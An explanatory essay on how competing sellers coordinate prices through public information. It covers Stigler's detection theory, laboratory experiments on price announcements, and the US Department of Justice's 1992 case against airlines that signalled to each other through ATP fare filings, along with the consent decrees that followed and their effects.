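# Price coordination through public information, and its lessons for markets of AI agents

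## How can public information help competitors raise prices?

Price coordination is conduct by which competing sellers keep their prices above the competitive level. Its familiar form is the secret cartel, whose members agree on prices and hide the evidence, but sellers can also coordinate through information that anyone can read, such as a database of air fares, a government website that lists petrol prices, or a press release about next month's price increase. *Collusion in Plain Sight* (Harrington, 2022) is the first systematic collection of cases in which firms used public announcements this way, and it covers conduct from 2001 to 2016. Older and better documented cases come from US airlines, Danish concrete makers and petrol retailers in several countries. Sellers are now handing their pricing to pricing agents, software that sets a seller's prices by itself. These agents can read a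 rival's public price and respond to it without a human seeing either the price or the response.

These markets are oligopolies, meaning that they have so few sellers that each one's price noticeably affects the sales of the others.

### The competitive price

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Both buy fuel at 1.50 a litre, drivers will pay up to 1.70, and every driver chooses the cheaper station. If both charge 1.70, they split the customers and both do well. But either could charge 1.69 and take all the customers, the other would respond with 1.68, and they would keep undercutting each other until the price fell to about 1.50. This is the competitive price, which results when each seller does what is best for itself in the current period alone.

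In this simplified example, the competitive price equals cost. If the stations were a kilometre apart, or one had a better shop, some drivers would not switch to save a cent, and the competitive price would be somewhat above cost. A high margin (the selling price less the seller's cost) is therefore weak evidence of coordination, which makes markets with few sellers harder to investigate.

The stations can get back to 1.70 in two ways. In explicit collusion, also called price fixing, they agree on the price by communicating with each other. In tacit coordination, they keep the price up by watching and responding to each other, without an express agreement. Economists usually call this "tacit collusion", though Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, concede that "coordination" would be the better word for lawyers,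 since the sellers need not communicate. Drivers pay 1.70 either way, but the law generally punishes price fixing and leaves purely tacit coordination alone.

### Three tasks: terms, detection, punishment

The OECD's *Unilateral Disclosure of Information with Anticompetitive Effects* (2012), a background paper for competition officials, lists three things rivals must do to raise prices together, whether or not they meet: settle on terms, notice when someone deviates from them, and punish the deviation.

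Settling on terms is difficult. In theory, sellers who are patient enough can sustain almost any price between the competitive price and the monopoly price, but the theory does not predict which one a given industry will reach. Our two stations may both want to raise prices but fail to coordinate because one aims for 1.65 on Monday and the other for 1.70 on Thursday. They need a focal point, which is a price, day or size of increase that rivals settle on because each expects the others to choose it. A round number, last year's price or a published figure can serve as one.

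Competitors can also raise prices through price leadership, in which one seller changes its price first and the others follow. The OECD paper distinguishes three kinds. A dominant firm may set a price that small rivals take as given. A "barometric" leader is better informed, so the others treat its price change as news about costs or demand, and they would have reached the same price anyway. In collusive leadership, the first price change is a proposal, which the others accept by following. All three can look alike from outside, so a record of who moved first does little by itself to show which kind occurred.

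The simplest punishment is to go back to competing. Ivaldi and colleagues set two conditions for any punishment: it must cost the deviator enough to deter, and the other firms must still want to carry it out once someone has deviated. A return to the competitive price easily meets the second condition, because each seller is then doing what is best for it in the short run. A price war below that level hurts the deviator more, but it also costs the firms that wage it, so they need some long-run reason to go through with it.

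### Stigler and the secret discount

Information matters most for the middle task, noticing. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that sellers in an oligopoly want to coordinate and argued that secret discounts stop them. A seller who secretly undercuts the common price earns more than one who keeps to it, so some seller will do it unless the others can find out. If they find out, they match the cut and it gains nothing. If they learn of cuts only slowly and incompletely, they have to keep the common price close to the competitive one, where undercutting gains little.

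Sellers have difficulty detecting a rival's secret price cut. The rival may hide the discount in some other term of the deal. Stigler thought customers were unreliable sources, because they invent offers to test a rival and learn to keep quiet if they lose the discount whenever they disclose it. So sellers look for price cuts by counting the customers they lose. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare this to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds of 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky. After 400 losses in 1,000 rounds, the player will suspect the die, but by then the cheating will have gone on for a long time.

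Stigler considered a market with 20 sellers and 200 buyers, nine in ten of whom normally stay with their supplier. He calculated that a seller secretly cutting its price could add about 30 per cent to its sales at the expense of nine rivals before any of them had statistical grounds for suspicion. If those nine merged, and so combined their sales records, the figure fell to 14 per cent. Pooling sales data therefore roughly halves the sales a secret price cutter can gain undetected, even if rivals never see its prices.

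Competitors can detect a discount even more easily if they can see the price itself. Stigler called sealed bids that an official opens in public, with each bidder's name and price, "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting", and he predicted that coordination would work best against buyers who truthfully report what sellers offered them. He also noted that discounts are harder to hide when more customers get them. If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about a discount to any one customer, the chance that it hears of at least one is 63 per cent with 100 customers, and with 1,000 it is practically certain to hear. A petrol station cannot hide its price from the station opposite, but publishing prices helps the rival notice a change sooner. A concrete maker that negotiates with a handful of builders can keep its prices secret, so publishing them can expose discounts that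 rivals would almost never have detected. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2007) reports that Danish concrete prices rose 15 to 20 per cent within six months after the government began publishing them.

Stigler admitted that his own evidence was thin. For instance, he found that among eight steel products in 1939, those with the most scattered transaction prices also had the largest average discounts from list price. This fits his theory, but roughly the same pattern would appear simply because a few large discounts raise both the average discount and the scatter of prices.

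### How slow detection undoes coordination

A delay in detection matters even if detection is certain in the end. The calculation below shows why, using the most extreme case of Overgaard and Møllgaard's general condition.

Let *n* equal sellers share a market that yields a total profit of *M* per period at the coordinated price. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit next period, so that *d* = 0.9 means that a seller counts 100 next period as 90 now. A seller who keeps to the common price earns *M/n* in every period, which is worth

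M/n × (1 + d + d² + …) = M / (n(1 − d)).

A seller who shaves its price takes the whole market. It earns *M* for the *L* periods before the rivals notice and respond, and after that everybody charges the competitive price and earns nothing. This is worth

M × (1 + d + … + d^(L−1)) = M(1 − d^L) / (1 − d).

The cut does not pay if the first amount is at least as large as the second. *M* and (1 − d) drop out, leaving

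**d^L ≥ 1 − 1/n.**

If *M* = 100 and *d* = 0.9, each of two sellers earns 50 a period by keeping to the coordinated price, which is worth 500 over time. A price cut that goes unnoticed for six periods is worth about 469, so coordination holds. If the cut goes unnoticed for seven periods, it is worth about 522, and coordination fails. With four sellers, keeping to the coordinated price is worth only 250 to each. A cut is worth 190 if it goes unnoticed for two periods and 271 if it goes unnoticed for three, so coordination holds only if the lag is two periods or less. Extra sellers make coordination harder because each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by taking the others' shares.

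| Equal sellers | d^L must be at least | Longest lag that holds at d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3 periods |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2 periods |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 period |

Unreliable detection works much like slow detection. Suppose rivals notice a one-period price cut with some probability and carry on as before if they miss it. On the same figures, a one-in-nine chance of detection is enough to deter a cut when there are two sellers, but with four the chance must be one in three.

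The algebra makes strong assumptions: the sellers offer the same product at the same cost, each can serve the whole market, all buyers switch at once, demand is steady, nobody new enters, and the punishment lasts forever. Some are easy to relax. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if an outsider may enter for a period with probability *m*, the discount factor that two sellers need (with *L* = 1) rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − *m*), because entry would spoil future profits whether or not the sellers kept prices high. Growing demand lowers the required discount factor, provided it attracts no entrants.

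Unsteady demand has a larger effect on coordination. If a seller cannot tell a slump from a rival's secret price cut, it has to respond to both in the same way, or rivals could undercut it without being punished. Price wars then break out even when nobody has cheated. In a model by Ivaldi and colleagues, demand sometimes vanishes for a period, and two sellers cannot coordinate at all if this happens more than half the time. Data on rivals' actual prices would let sellers avoid needless price wars.

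The formula is a poor guide to whether a particular market will coordinate. If sellers discounted the future only at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, two sellers could sustain coordination even if price cuts went undetected for seven years, and four sellers could do so with a lag of three years. Nearly every small oligopoly would then be coordinating, even where discounts were secret. Real sellers presumably discount the future for other reasons too, such as entry by new competitors or the chance that the understanding collapses on its own, and they may never have settled on terms in the first place. The general result, that a price cut is less profitable the sooner rivals see it, is much more reliable than the formula's exact numbers.

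### The same data in buyers' hands

Published prices also help buyers. Comparing sellers takes time, so some customers do not compare. Sellers with these captive customers can charge well above cost, even when there are many sellers and no coordination. A price board, meaning a public listing of all sellers' prices in a market, lets buyers compare prices at a glance. More buyers then go to the cheapest seller, which lowers the competitive price.

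If sellers are already coordinating, it is harder to tell whether better informed buyers will raise or lower prices. They make a price cut more tempting, since more of them will switch to the cheaper seller. But they also increase what a seller loses when coordination ends, since sellers with no captive customers make very little profit when they compete. Overgaard and Møllgaard write the condition for coordination as d ≥ T/(T + A), where *d* is the weight a seller gives to next period's profit relative to this period's, *T* is the one-period gain from cutting the price, and *A* is the profit per period that a seller loses once coordination ends.

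The two effects can cancel, as an invented example shows. Two sellers each earn 50 at the coordinated price. With badly informed buyers, a seller who cuts its price earns 60, and open competition would leave each seller 40. *T* and *A* are both 10, so the discount factor must be at least 0.5 for coordination to last. With perfectly informed buyers, the price cutter earns 100 and open competition would leave each seller nothing. *T* and *A* are then both 50, and the threshold is still 0.5. With slightly different figures, better information could raise or lower the threshold. Overgaard and Møllgaard draw no general policy conclusion from this. They find it easier to write down models in which informed buyers weaken coordination, but add that full transparency may not be the best choice with about two to five sellers.

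Ideally, buyers could read the price list and sellers could not. The same paper calls this a caricature, since it is hard to imagine how information could reach every buyer without sellers seeing it too. In practice, a lot depends on whether buyers or competitors react first. If drivers change stations within the hour and the station opposite needs a day to respond, a price cut is profitable. If the station opposite matches the cut in five minutes, the station that cut first loses margin without gaining customers.

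### Facts and plans, promises and signals

Data on current and past prices help mainly with the second task, noticing, while statements about the future help with the first, settling on terms. A station that raises its price today loses customers, possibly many, until its rivals follow. If it instead announces an increase for next month, it loses no customers while it waits to see whether rivals announce the same, and it can adjust or drop the plan if they don't.

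Such an announcement is a non-binding price signal if nobody can yet buy at the announced price and the seller can withdraw it without losing anything. A binding announcement is one the seller has to honour, so the seller will lose sales if it has misjudged its rivals, and buyers can plan around the price. Both the OECD paper and Overgaard and Møllgaard are more lenient towards binding announcements for these reasons. But a seller bound to a high price also has less freedom to undercut it later, which can make coordination more stable, according to the European Commission guidelines quoted in the OECD paper.

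Sellers have reason to ignore a rival's non-binding announcement of a price increase, because each seller would like the others to raise prices first. But a seller may well want to follow through if the others believe it, and they can check afterwards whether it did. Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016), in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, tested this in a laboratory. Students played sellers of an identical product for at least 40 rounds. The competitive price was 54 or 55, and the price that maximised joint profit was 102. In some groups the sellers could not communicate, in some each seller could announce one non-binding price before every round, and in some they could chat freely online.

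When two sellers had identical costs, the number of rounds (out of 40) in which both charged the same price above the competitive level rose from about 5 without announcements to 13 with them, though there were few groups and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. About a third of these pairs reached high and stable profits, while many others failed to coordinate. When the two sellers had different costs, announcements raised prices without producing a steady pattern. With three sellers, announcements barely changed the average price, which was 57.7 with them and 56.3 without. The experimenters' explanation is that seller 2 may believe seller 1's announcement and still wonder whether seller 3 believes it, and a single number cannot remove that doubt. Free chat raised prices in every market structure where the experimenters tried it, including groups of four.

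That agrees with a comparison by the economists Davies and Olczak. In experiments, successful tacit coordination is largely limited to very small groups, while prosecuted cartels have six members on average and often more. Larger groups seem to need to talk, although prosecuted cartels are a skewed sample because talking leaves evidence that can get a cartel caught. But the students could convey very little with one number per round. The OECD paper cites earlier experiments in which single proposals had little lasting effect, while several rounds of proposal and reply kept prices up. Firms can communicate far more than the students could if their industry's public channel lets them revise their offers, attach dates to them and answer each other market by market.

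It also matters whether customers can see the data. The OECD paper counts an information exchange as genuinely public only if customers can get the data as easily as suppliers can, and for free. Data shared only among sellers help them detect each other's price changes sooner but don't help customers compare prices. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) describes an Australian service that showed five large petrol retailers one another's prices at each station every 15 or 30 minutes, while drivers had no access to the data.

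Kühn (2001), in *Fighting collusion by regulating communication between firms*, argued that authorities should target the communication most likely to help coordination, and Overgaard and Møllgaard turn his argument into a rough ranking. They would ban private exchanges of future prices. They would generally allow public announcements of future prices, especially binding ones, but look closely at doubtful cases. They regard exchanges between rivals of firm-by-firm figures on past and current prices as highly suspect, unless the firms can prove a benefit. Industry averages worry them least, because an average hides which firm cut its price, although it does not hide much when there are only three or four sellers.

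## How did US airlines negotiate fares through a public filing system?

In December 1992 the US Department of Justice sued eight airlines (Alaska, American, Continental, Delta, Northwest, TWA, United and USAir) for fixing prices through the computer system that distributed their fares. The Department argued that the airlines had bargained through their fare filings, which each of them could read every working day, so its case did not depend on secret meetings. United and USAir settled at once and the other six settled in March 1994, all without admitting anything. No court decided whether the airlines had agreed on prices, so the government's account of what they meant by their filings remains an allegation.

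### What ATP distributed, and to whom

The Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP) owned the system. It collected fares from nearly every US airline and sent them to the airlines and to the reservation systems travel agents used. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992), which explains the suit and the first settlement, all eight airlines were part-owners of ATP, and several had people on its board.

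For each fare, an airline filed a code for the type of ticket (such as "F" for first class), the price, the permitted routing, and rules such as how far ahead the passenger had to book. It could also attach up to two footnotes, which usually held dates. The first ticket date was the day the fare would go on sale, and the last ticket date was the day sales would end. Separate travel dates limited when the passenger could fly. Each footnote had a short code, such as "A" or "32", called a footnote designator.

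The airlines did not have to keep to their ticket dates, and they often changed the dates or withdrew the fares. A fare with a first ticket date two weeks away was therefore a non-binding price signal.

Airlines sent their fare changes to ATP at least once every weekday, and ATP distributed everyone's changes at least as often. If an airline filed a fare two weeks before passengers could pay it, rivals had about ten working days to respond.

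Airlines could see much more of this data than travel agents could. The airlines' programs produced daily reports on all markets, sorted so that an analyst could pick out fares with a shared date or designator. The reservation systems showed travel agents one market at a time, usually for one flight on one day, and left out the designators. An agent could look up the fare from Dallas to Chicago but could not see that the airline had tied it to a fare from Dallas to Atlanta. The Department called the exchange "essentially private" for this reason. The fares on sale were public by the OECD's test of equal access for customers, but the designators failed that test.

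The airlines hardly needed the dates and codes to notice a price cut, because they could all see current fares and check in the reservation systems whether a rival still had discounted seats. Stigler's problem of the secret discount was therefore small. Agreeing on terms was much harder. Each airline earned the most on routes to and from its hubs, the airports where it gathered connecting passengers, and it wanted high fares there. Rivals with different costs and passengers often preferred a different fare. There were also thousands of routes, each with many constantly changing fares, so a round number or last year's price could not serve as a focal point for all of them.

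### Raising a fare without losing a customer

The Department alleged two types of agreement, lasting from April 1988 or earlier until at least May 1990. In the first type, the airlines agreed to raise fares. One airline filed higher fares on a set of routes, with a first ticket date about two weeks away, and put a last ticket date on the old fares. It usually gave all the new fares the same footnote designator so that rivals could see which belonged together.

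Rivals that agreed filed the same fares on the same routes with the same date, while those that disagreed filed different amounts, or added or left out routes and ticket types. If the airlines had not all matched as the date approached, they postponed it and kept negotiating.

In this invented example, three airlines serve two routes, and every ticket costs $200 at the start.

| Day | Airline | Filing | Fare on sale |
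|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $240 on both routes from day 15 | $200 |
| 2 | B | $220 on both routes from day 15 | $200 |
| 4 | C | $240 on route 1 only, from day 15 | $200 |
| 11 | A | $220 on both routes, postponed to day 22 | $200 |
| 12 | B and C | the same as A | $200 |
| 22 | all | the new fares go on sale | $220 |

Passengers go on paying $200 for those three weeks, so no airline loses a customer by proposing a higher fare. Real proposals could cover thousands of routes and take several weeks. *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), the Department of Justice's notice of its settlement with the last six airlines, quotes a Continental employee who explained that an airline could delay the new fares "again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other carriers.

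In the example, Airline C gives way on route 2. The Department alleged that the airlines had two ways to get such a holdout to agree. If the holdout wanted a smaller increase or none, the others filed low fares on routes that mattered to it and offered to remove them once it agreed. If it wanted to raise fewer fares than the others did, they refused to raise any until it accepted the whole set. Airlines also traded increases. One might accept a higher fare than it liked on a rival's hub routes, and in return the rival would charge more on routes to the first airline's hub.

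Unlike the students in the experiment by Harrington and colleagues, who could give only one number per round, an airline could use ATP to specify the fare, the routes and the starting date, see every reply, and revise its offer before anyone paid the fare. That may be why as many as eight airlines could coordinate without talking, if the Department was right that they did.

### Trading one discount for another

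In the second type of agreement, the airlines ended discounts that passengers were already buying. The simple version worked like a fare increase. An airline put a last ticket date on the discounts it wanted to end, and the others replied with dates of their own. Once they had all put the same date on the same fares, the discounts expired together.

An airline could also target a single rival's discount. The 1992 statement describes a trade of this kind between two airlines, A and B. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the usual fare is $200 on two routes, one especially profitable for A and the other important to B.

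1. A decides, for its own reasons, to sell a $99 fare on B's route.
2. B files a $99 fare on A's route, with a last ticket date five days away. It marks the fare with designator "32", which it has put on no other fare ending that day, so that the fare stands out in A's reports.
3. B gives the new fare a code similar to the one on A's discount. It may also match A's $99 fare on its own route, with designator "32" and the same last ticket date, to make the link plainer still.
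4. A puts that last ticket date on its original discount.
5. Five days later all the $99 fares expire, and both routes return to $200.

The Department read step 2 as B's offer to remove its discount if A removed its own, and step 4 as A's acceptance. The trade can benefit both airlines. Suppose A's discount earns it an extra $10,000 a day on B's route, while B's discount costs A $30,000 a day on A's route. A would gain $20,000 a day if both discounts ended. B would get its old fare back on the route it cares about, and passengers on both routes would pay $101 more.

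The Department's best-documented example dates from April 1989. American was offering discounts on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, both American hubs. Delta had many empty seats on that route and offered the discounts on all of its flights there. American responded with three filings.

| American's filing | The government's reading |
|---|---|
| The discount on all its own Dallas–Chicago flights, with a last ticket date a few days away | American did not want the discount to continue on all flights |
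| The same discount on two flights only, with a first ticket date in the future | It wanted the discount limited to a few flights |
| The same fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same designator and last ticket date | It would withdraw these if Delta limited its Dallas–Chicago discount |

A pricing employee at Delta noticed the matching amounts and footnotes and called the Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta withdrew its discount and filed one that covered only two specific flights. American then removed its Dallas–Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. The Department took this as proof that American had meant the date for Delta and not for passengers. The price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138 for many travellers.

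The employee's note is strong evidence that Delta understood why American had cut its fares, but weaker evidence of an agreement. Delta could have seen that its discount had provoked a costly response and backed down on its own. The government's case for an agreement rested more on two other filings, in which American set out what it wanted Delta to do instead, and on how precisely Delta complied.

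### Marking a price cut as punishment

Besides settling on terms, the airlines had to punish any rival that undercut the common fare, and with thousands of routes a punishment was easy to misread. An airline that saw a new low fare between Dallas and Atlanta could not tell from the amount alone whether American was punishing Delta or had started to compete there. If it guessed wrong, it might cut its own fares and turn a punishment meant for one airline into a general price war. Even the airline being punished might not know which of its many recent fare changes had provoked it.

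The codes and dates removed much of this doubt, according to the Department. An airline could set its low fare at the same amount as the discounted fare it objected to. It could also match that discount on the original route and put the same designator on both its fares, so that the rival could see which discount had prompted the low fare. The short last ticket date showed that the low fare was temporary. Other airlines could see the same link in their daily reports, so they had less reason to treat the cut as a new deviation and retaliate. Clear labels thus made punishment cheaper for the airline carrying it out and more likely to work, which made discounting less attractive.

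Designators suited this purpose because airlines could choose them freely. The Department found that an airline would use several footnotes with different designators and identical dates. The choice between two such footnotes made no difference to anyone selling a ticket, but a rival's analyst could use it to tell which fares belonged to which offer.

### The two counts

The suit had two counts under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. In the first, the Department accused the airlines of using ATP to make a series of agreements fixing prices on particular routes between 1988 and 1990. Price fixing is illegal *per se*, meaning a court does not consider whether it had any benefits.

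The second count concerned the system itself and named ATP as well as the airlines. The Department alleged that from at least April 1988 until the day of the suit, they had jointly run ATP in a way that made coordination needlessly easy. A court would have judged this count under the "rule of reason", weighing the arrangement's harm to competition against its benefits. The Department accepted that some coordination was inevitable with so few competitors on many routes, but argued that the ticket dates and designators made it more frequent and more successful than it would otherwise have been, even where the airlines reached no agreement on price.

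The second count could therefore have succeeded even if the first had failed. A judge might have doubted that American and Delta made a deal in April 1989 but still found that the airlines had no good reason to send each other fares that nobody could buy. On the second count, though, any benefit to passengers would have helped the airlines' defence, so they had reason to insist that passengers benefited.

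The Department brought a civil case, although price fixing can also be a crime. It explained why in a letter printed in a second notice with the same title, the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), published that June. It mainly wanted to stop the practice. It also expected difficulty proving beyond reasonable doubt that the airlines had intended to fix prices, because they had inherited advance filing from the years when the government regulated fares. In a civil case it needed only to show that a violation was more likely than not, and it was confident it "could easily have met that burden at trial".

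Passengers had already brought their own suit. In August 1991, a federal judge allowed up to 12.5 million of them to sue nine airlines as a group over similar claims that the airlines had communicated through ATP (Los Angeles Times, 1991). The nine included Midway and Pan American, which the government did not sue. The airlines later agreed to settle the passengers' suit with nearly $500 million in ticket vouchers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares* (1994).

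### Reading filings as offers and acceptances

The Department of Justice investigated the airlines for three years, according to its press release *Justice Department Files Price Fixing Suit Against Eight Airlines* (1992). The Department identified more than fifty agreements affecting hundreds of routes, from New York–Chicago down to the route between Klamath Falls, Oregon, and Tampa, Florida.

To count as an agreement, a set of filings had to contain something like an offer, a negotiation and an acceptance. The economist Jonathan Baker, who had worked on the case for the government, explained in a speech how the airlines did this (Baker 1996). An airline would typically offer to raise one fare if, and only if, another airline raised a different fare. Once all the proposals were consistent with each other, the airlines let them take effect. Anyone who knew the code could therefore read both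 the negotiation and the resulting deal in the filings.

That reading needed support, because airlines that just watch and follow each other also end up with matching fares. US law does not treat this price leadership as an agreement. Baker gave the practical reason that a court cannot order a firm to ignore its rivals' prices, so the court's only remedy would be to set prices itself. The government had to show that the airlines had negotiated and exchanged assurances, which a court can forbid. Baker pointed to three aspects of the evidence.

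The first was how much the airlines communicated. Most of it was what economists call "cheap talk", meaning messages that are easy to send and don't commit the sender to anything. The fares involved were either not yet on sale or on sale so briefly that few people bought them. Baker thought the airlines probably conveyed more through their computers than conspirators meeting in a hotel room would.

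The second was how complicated the outcomes were. Airlines that only follow a leader would probably settle on simple rules, such as raising all fares by the same percentage. Here, one airline would tie a fare change on one route to a change on another, and rivals would revise the proposal and add routes of their own, until all of them reached the same set of changes. The linked routes were usually unrelated in cost or demand. More expensive fuel might explain why all the airlines raised fares, but not why a discount from Dallas to Atlanta should end on the same day as one from Dallas to Chicago.

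Third, the airlines' innocent explanations looked weak. Travel agents never received the designators, and the ticket dates, which might have been useful to passengers, were often wrong.

The argument from complexity seems the strongest of the three, since advance filing could produce many messages without any deal, and a useless code may be left over from earlier use. But Baker was describing his own side's case, and no opposing expert challenged it before a judge. The government also chose the fifty agreements it presented from an enormous number of filings. A fair test would measure how often similar links and matching dates appeared by chance or without any change in fares, but the settlement notices don't include that figure.

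Severin Borenstein, another economist, described the dispute in "Rapid Price Communication and Coordination", a 2004 chapter of the casebook *The antitrust revolution*. The book groups it with other cases about conduct between competitors, including bid rigging for school milk in Ohio and the international lysine cartel, which were much closer to classic secret cartels than the ATP filings were.

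All estimates of the cost to passengers are uncertain. Baker calculated for the government that passengers had paid at least $11 million too much because of a single agreement, counting only 29 of the 400 routes it affected. The Los Angeles Times reported that investigators put the total for all agreements at up to $1.9 billion between 1988 and 1992. That is roughly 1 per cent of what passengers spent, since the industry had sales of about $40 billion a year. Two economists, Morrison and Winston, had estimated that price leadership cost passengers $356 million a year in the 1980s. Baker considered this too low as a measure of what the government alleged, because they had looked for airlines whose fares followed a rival's in the next quarter, while most of the alleged negotiations began and ended within the same quarter.

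### The airlines' defence

Advance filing dates from the federal regulation of air fares, which the Civil Aeronautics Board approved until the late 1970s. Airlines had to file changes ahead of time so that the Board could review them. In the mid-1970s, a U.S. Senate subcommittee held a hearing on a bill to lengthen the notice from 30 days to 45. Its chairman, Senator Cannon, argued that travellers had too little warning of fare changes, which often caused chaos at the ticket counter. The airlines could therefore say that they had kept up a practice that Congress had once considered good for passengers. However, this history does little to explain the designators, or why an airline would postpone the same increase several times.

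The filing system's claimed benefit to passengers was advance notice of fare changes, which let them book before a discount ended or wait for a cheaper fare. At a House hearing in April 1993, reported in the Roanoke Times (1993), groups representing airlines, travel agents, consumers and businesses attacked the proposed settlement with United and USAir. Critics predicted that passengers would have to pay as soon as they reserved a discount ticket, because they would have no easy way of learning when the fare was about to rise. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia approved the settlement in *US v. Airline Tariff Pub. Co* (1993), although its opinion reports that more than 700 people and organisations submitted comments and that the overwhelming majority opposed the settlement.

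Michael London, a traveller who said he owned shares in one of the airlines, wrote to the Department about the second settlement in 1994. He said his travel agent used to search for reduced fares that would take effect later, and he saved money by planning his trips around them. The Department replied that airlines could still publish lower fares for later travel, as long as passengers could buy them now. It added that the settlement would ban only fares that nobody could buy yet, which had changed too often to be useful for planning.

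According to the Department's figures, ticket dates were wrong 54 per cent of the time on average. In 28 per cent of cases a fare was still on sale fifteen or more days after its last ticket date, and in 13 per cent the airline withdrew it before that date. No airline had a consistent policy on how much notice it gave.

These numbers weaken the airlines' case, but less than the headline figure alone would. A passenger who treated the last ticket date as a deadline would have missed the discount in no more than 13 per cent of cases. More often, the discount was still available after that date, so the false deadline could push people into booking sooner than they needed to. The errors also don't prove negotiation by themselves. An airline acting alone might announce an increase and then postpone it because rivals had not followed, which would also make its ticket dates wrong.

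Baker also gave a more general answer to the argument that buyers want warning of a price increase so that they can buy before it happens. If the notice is also what allows sellers to agree on the increase, buyers would be better off without either the notice or the increase. This is convincing only if the increase would not have happened anyway, which was the point in dispute. There was also some practical evidence, because the airlines had all stopped using most ticket dates well before March 1994. Travel agents told the Los Angeles Times that few customers had complained, and one called the earlier fears "totally unwarranted".

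The airlines' supporters also pointed to the industry's finances. James Oberstar, who chaired the House subcommittee, noted that airlines had lost $10 billion in three years and argued that heavier losses would have driven more of them out of business, leaving passengers with less competition. These losses don't rule out successful price fixing, because an airline can lose money even at a fare higher than competition would have produced. Most of the losses also came after May 1990, the latest date to which the government had definitely traced the alleged agreements.

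American defended itself most explicitly, in a January 1994 letter from its lawyer. The letter said that American believed its pricing practices were legal, and that it had refused to settle partly because the order against United and USAir left it unsure which similar practices were still allowed. The Department replied with a written list of examples of practices the order did not prohibit. American then agreed to settle, still denying that it had broken the law, because it had these assurances and wanted to avoid the burden and expense of a trial.

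## Did the court order stop the airlines from signalling?

Both settlements were consent decrees, which are court orders that the government and the defendants agree on without a trial. The court entered one against United and USAir in November 1993 and a nearly identical one against ATP and the other six airlines in August 1994. The decrees kept the ticket dates and codes out of most filings for ten years, but they seem to have affected fares for a much shorter time.

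### What the decrees banned

The first clause banned agreements on fares, which were illegal anyway. The other clauses dealt with messages.

| An airline could no longer | Use that this blocked |
|---|---|
| File a first ticket date or other details of planned fares | Proposing an increase before anyone had to pay it |
| File a last ticket date, with narrow exceptions | Proposing a day for a discount to end |
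| Show rivals its "tags", codes that group fares for processing | Linking fares on different routes by a new kind of label |
| File a fare meant solely to communicate its plans | Proposing an increase through a fare nobody would buy |
| Use two designators for identical footnotes, or one for an empty footnote | Marking the fares that belonged to one offer |
| Put anything in a fare code except the fare class and terms | Addressing a rival by putting its letters in the code |

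The ban on first ticket dates had no exceptions, so every fare an airline filed had to be available to buy. An airline could still set a last ticket date for a sale if it advertised the sale in general media or mass mailings that would reach a meaningful number of likely customers. It could also match a rival's sale without advertising, including the end date, on the same route or on one whose endpoints were within 100 miles of the rival's. It could then extend its own end date once to keep up with the rival's. The 1994 decree was slightly looser than the first, because it also let the airlines match sales by competitors outside the case.

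The ban on fares "intended solely to communicate" closed an obvious loophole. Without it, an airline could keep its $200 fare and file a second fare on the same terms at $240. The $240 fare would be on sale, but nobody would buy it while the $200 fare remained. The airline could wait for its rivals to file $240 fares too, then withdraw the $200 fare without having lost any passengers.

ATP had to stop showing airlines each other's fare changes before sending them to the reservation systems. It also could not distribute changes more often than at least one reservation system updated its fares. Otherwise the airlines could have exchanged several proposals in a day and withdrawn them before any travel agent saw them.

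### Proposals that put sales at risk

Nearly all of these rules follow the principle that an airline may send a message through its fares if a buyer could act on the message. The decrees expressly let airlines consider all public information about rivals' fares, and an airline could respond to a rival's low fare on one route with a low fare of its own on another.

The decree still let airlines respond to each other's fare increases, as the list of permitted practices that American obtained in January 1994 shows. In one example, Airline A files a 10 per cent fare increase at noon on a Friday, and the new fares go on sale at 5 p.m. On Saturday, Airline B raises the same fares by only 5 per cent. Both withdraw their increases. The next Friday, A raises its fares by 5 per cent, B matches, and the new fares stay. The Department of Justice said that the decree allowed this, even if it became a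 regular pattern, because an airline that raised its fares risked losing sales for at least 24 hours.

Trades across routes could also continue. In another example, Airline A offers a $101 fare on a route important to B. B matches it, offers $101 on a route important to A, and withdraws both fares after a day. A then withdraws its original fare. This exchange closely resembles the trade that the government had attacked as price fixing, but without the ticket dates and matching codes. The Department had no objection because passengers could buy all the fares.

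Proposing an increase through a real fare costs an airline more, but perhaps not much more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airline sells 40 tickets on a route on a Saturday and 100 on a weekday, all at $200. It tries $220 for one Saturday, its rivals don't follow, and half its customers go elsewhere. It loses $4,000 from the 20 who leave and gains $400 from the 20 who stay, so the failed attempt costs $3,600 in revenue. If the rivals had followed and nobody had stopped flying, the increase would have brought in an extra $2,000 every weekday, so two weekdays would have more than covered the loss. The cost adds up if the airlines need many rounds over thousands of routes, so the decrees probably hindered complicated bargains more than simple increases.

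The decrees also allowed an airline to say publicly that it expected fares to rise because of higher costs, provided it gave no effective date and no amounts for particular routes. Buyers could hardly use such general statements, but the Department thought they were unlikely to help airlines coordinate.

### Fares fell, then rose again

*Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (Miller, 2010) compared market segments that the case was more likely to affect with segments it was less likely to affect. Industry-wide changes, such as a rise in fuel costs, should affect both groups and largely cancel out in the comparison. Miller found that prices fell in response to the investigation but rose after the settlement, while the number of tickets sold in the affected markets declined.

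Miller also examined multimarket contact, the extent to which the same airlines compete on many routes and so can punish each other across them. Its importance declined and then recovered, as prices did. She concluded that the case had "at best a temporary effect on airline collusion".

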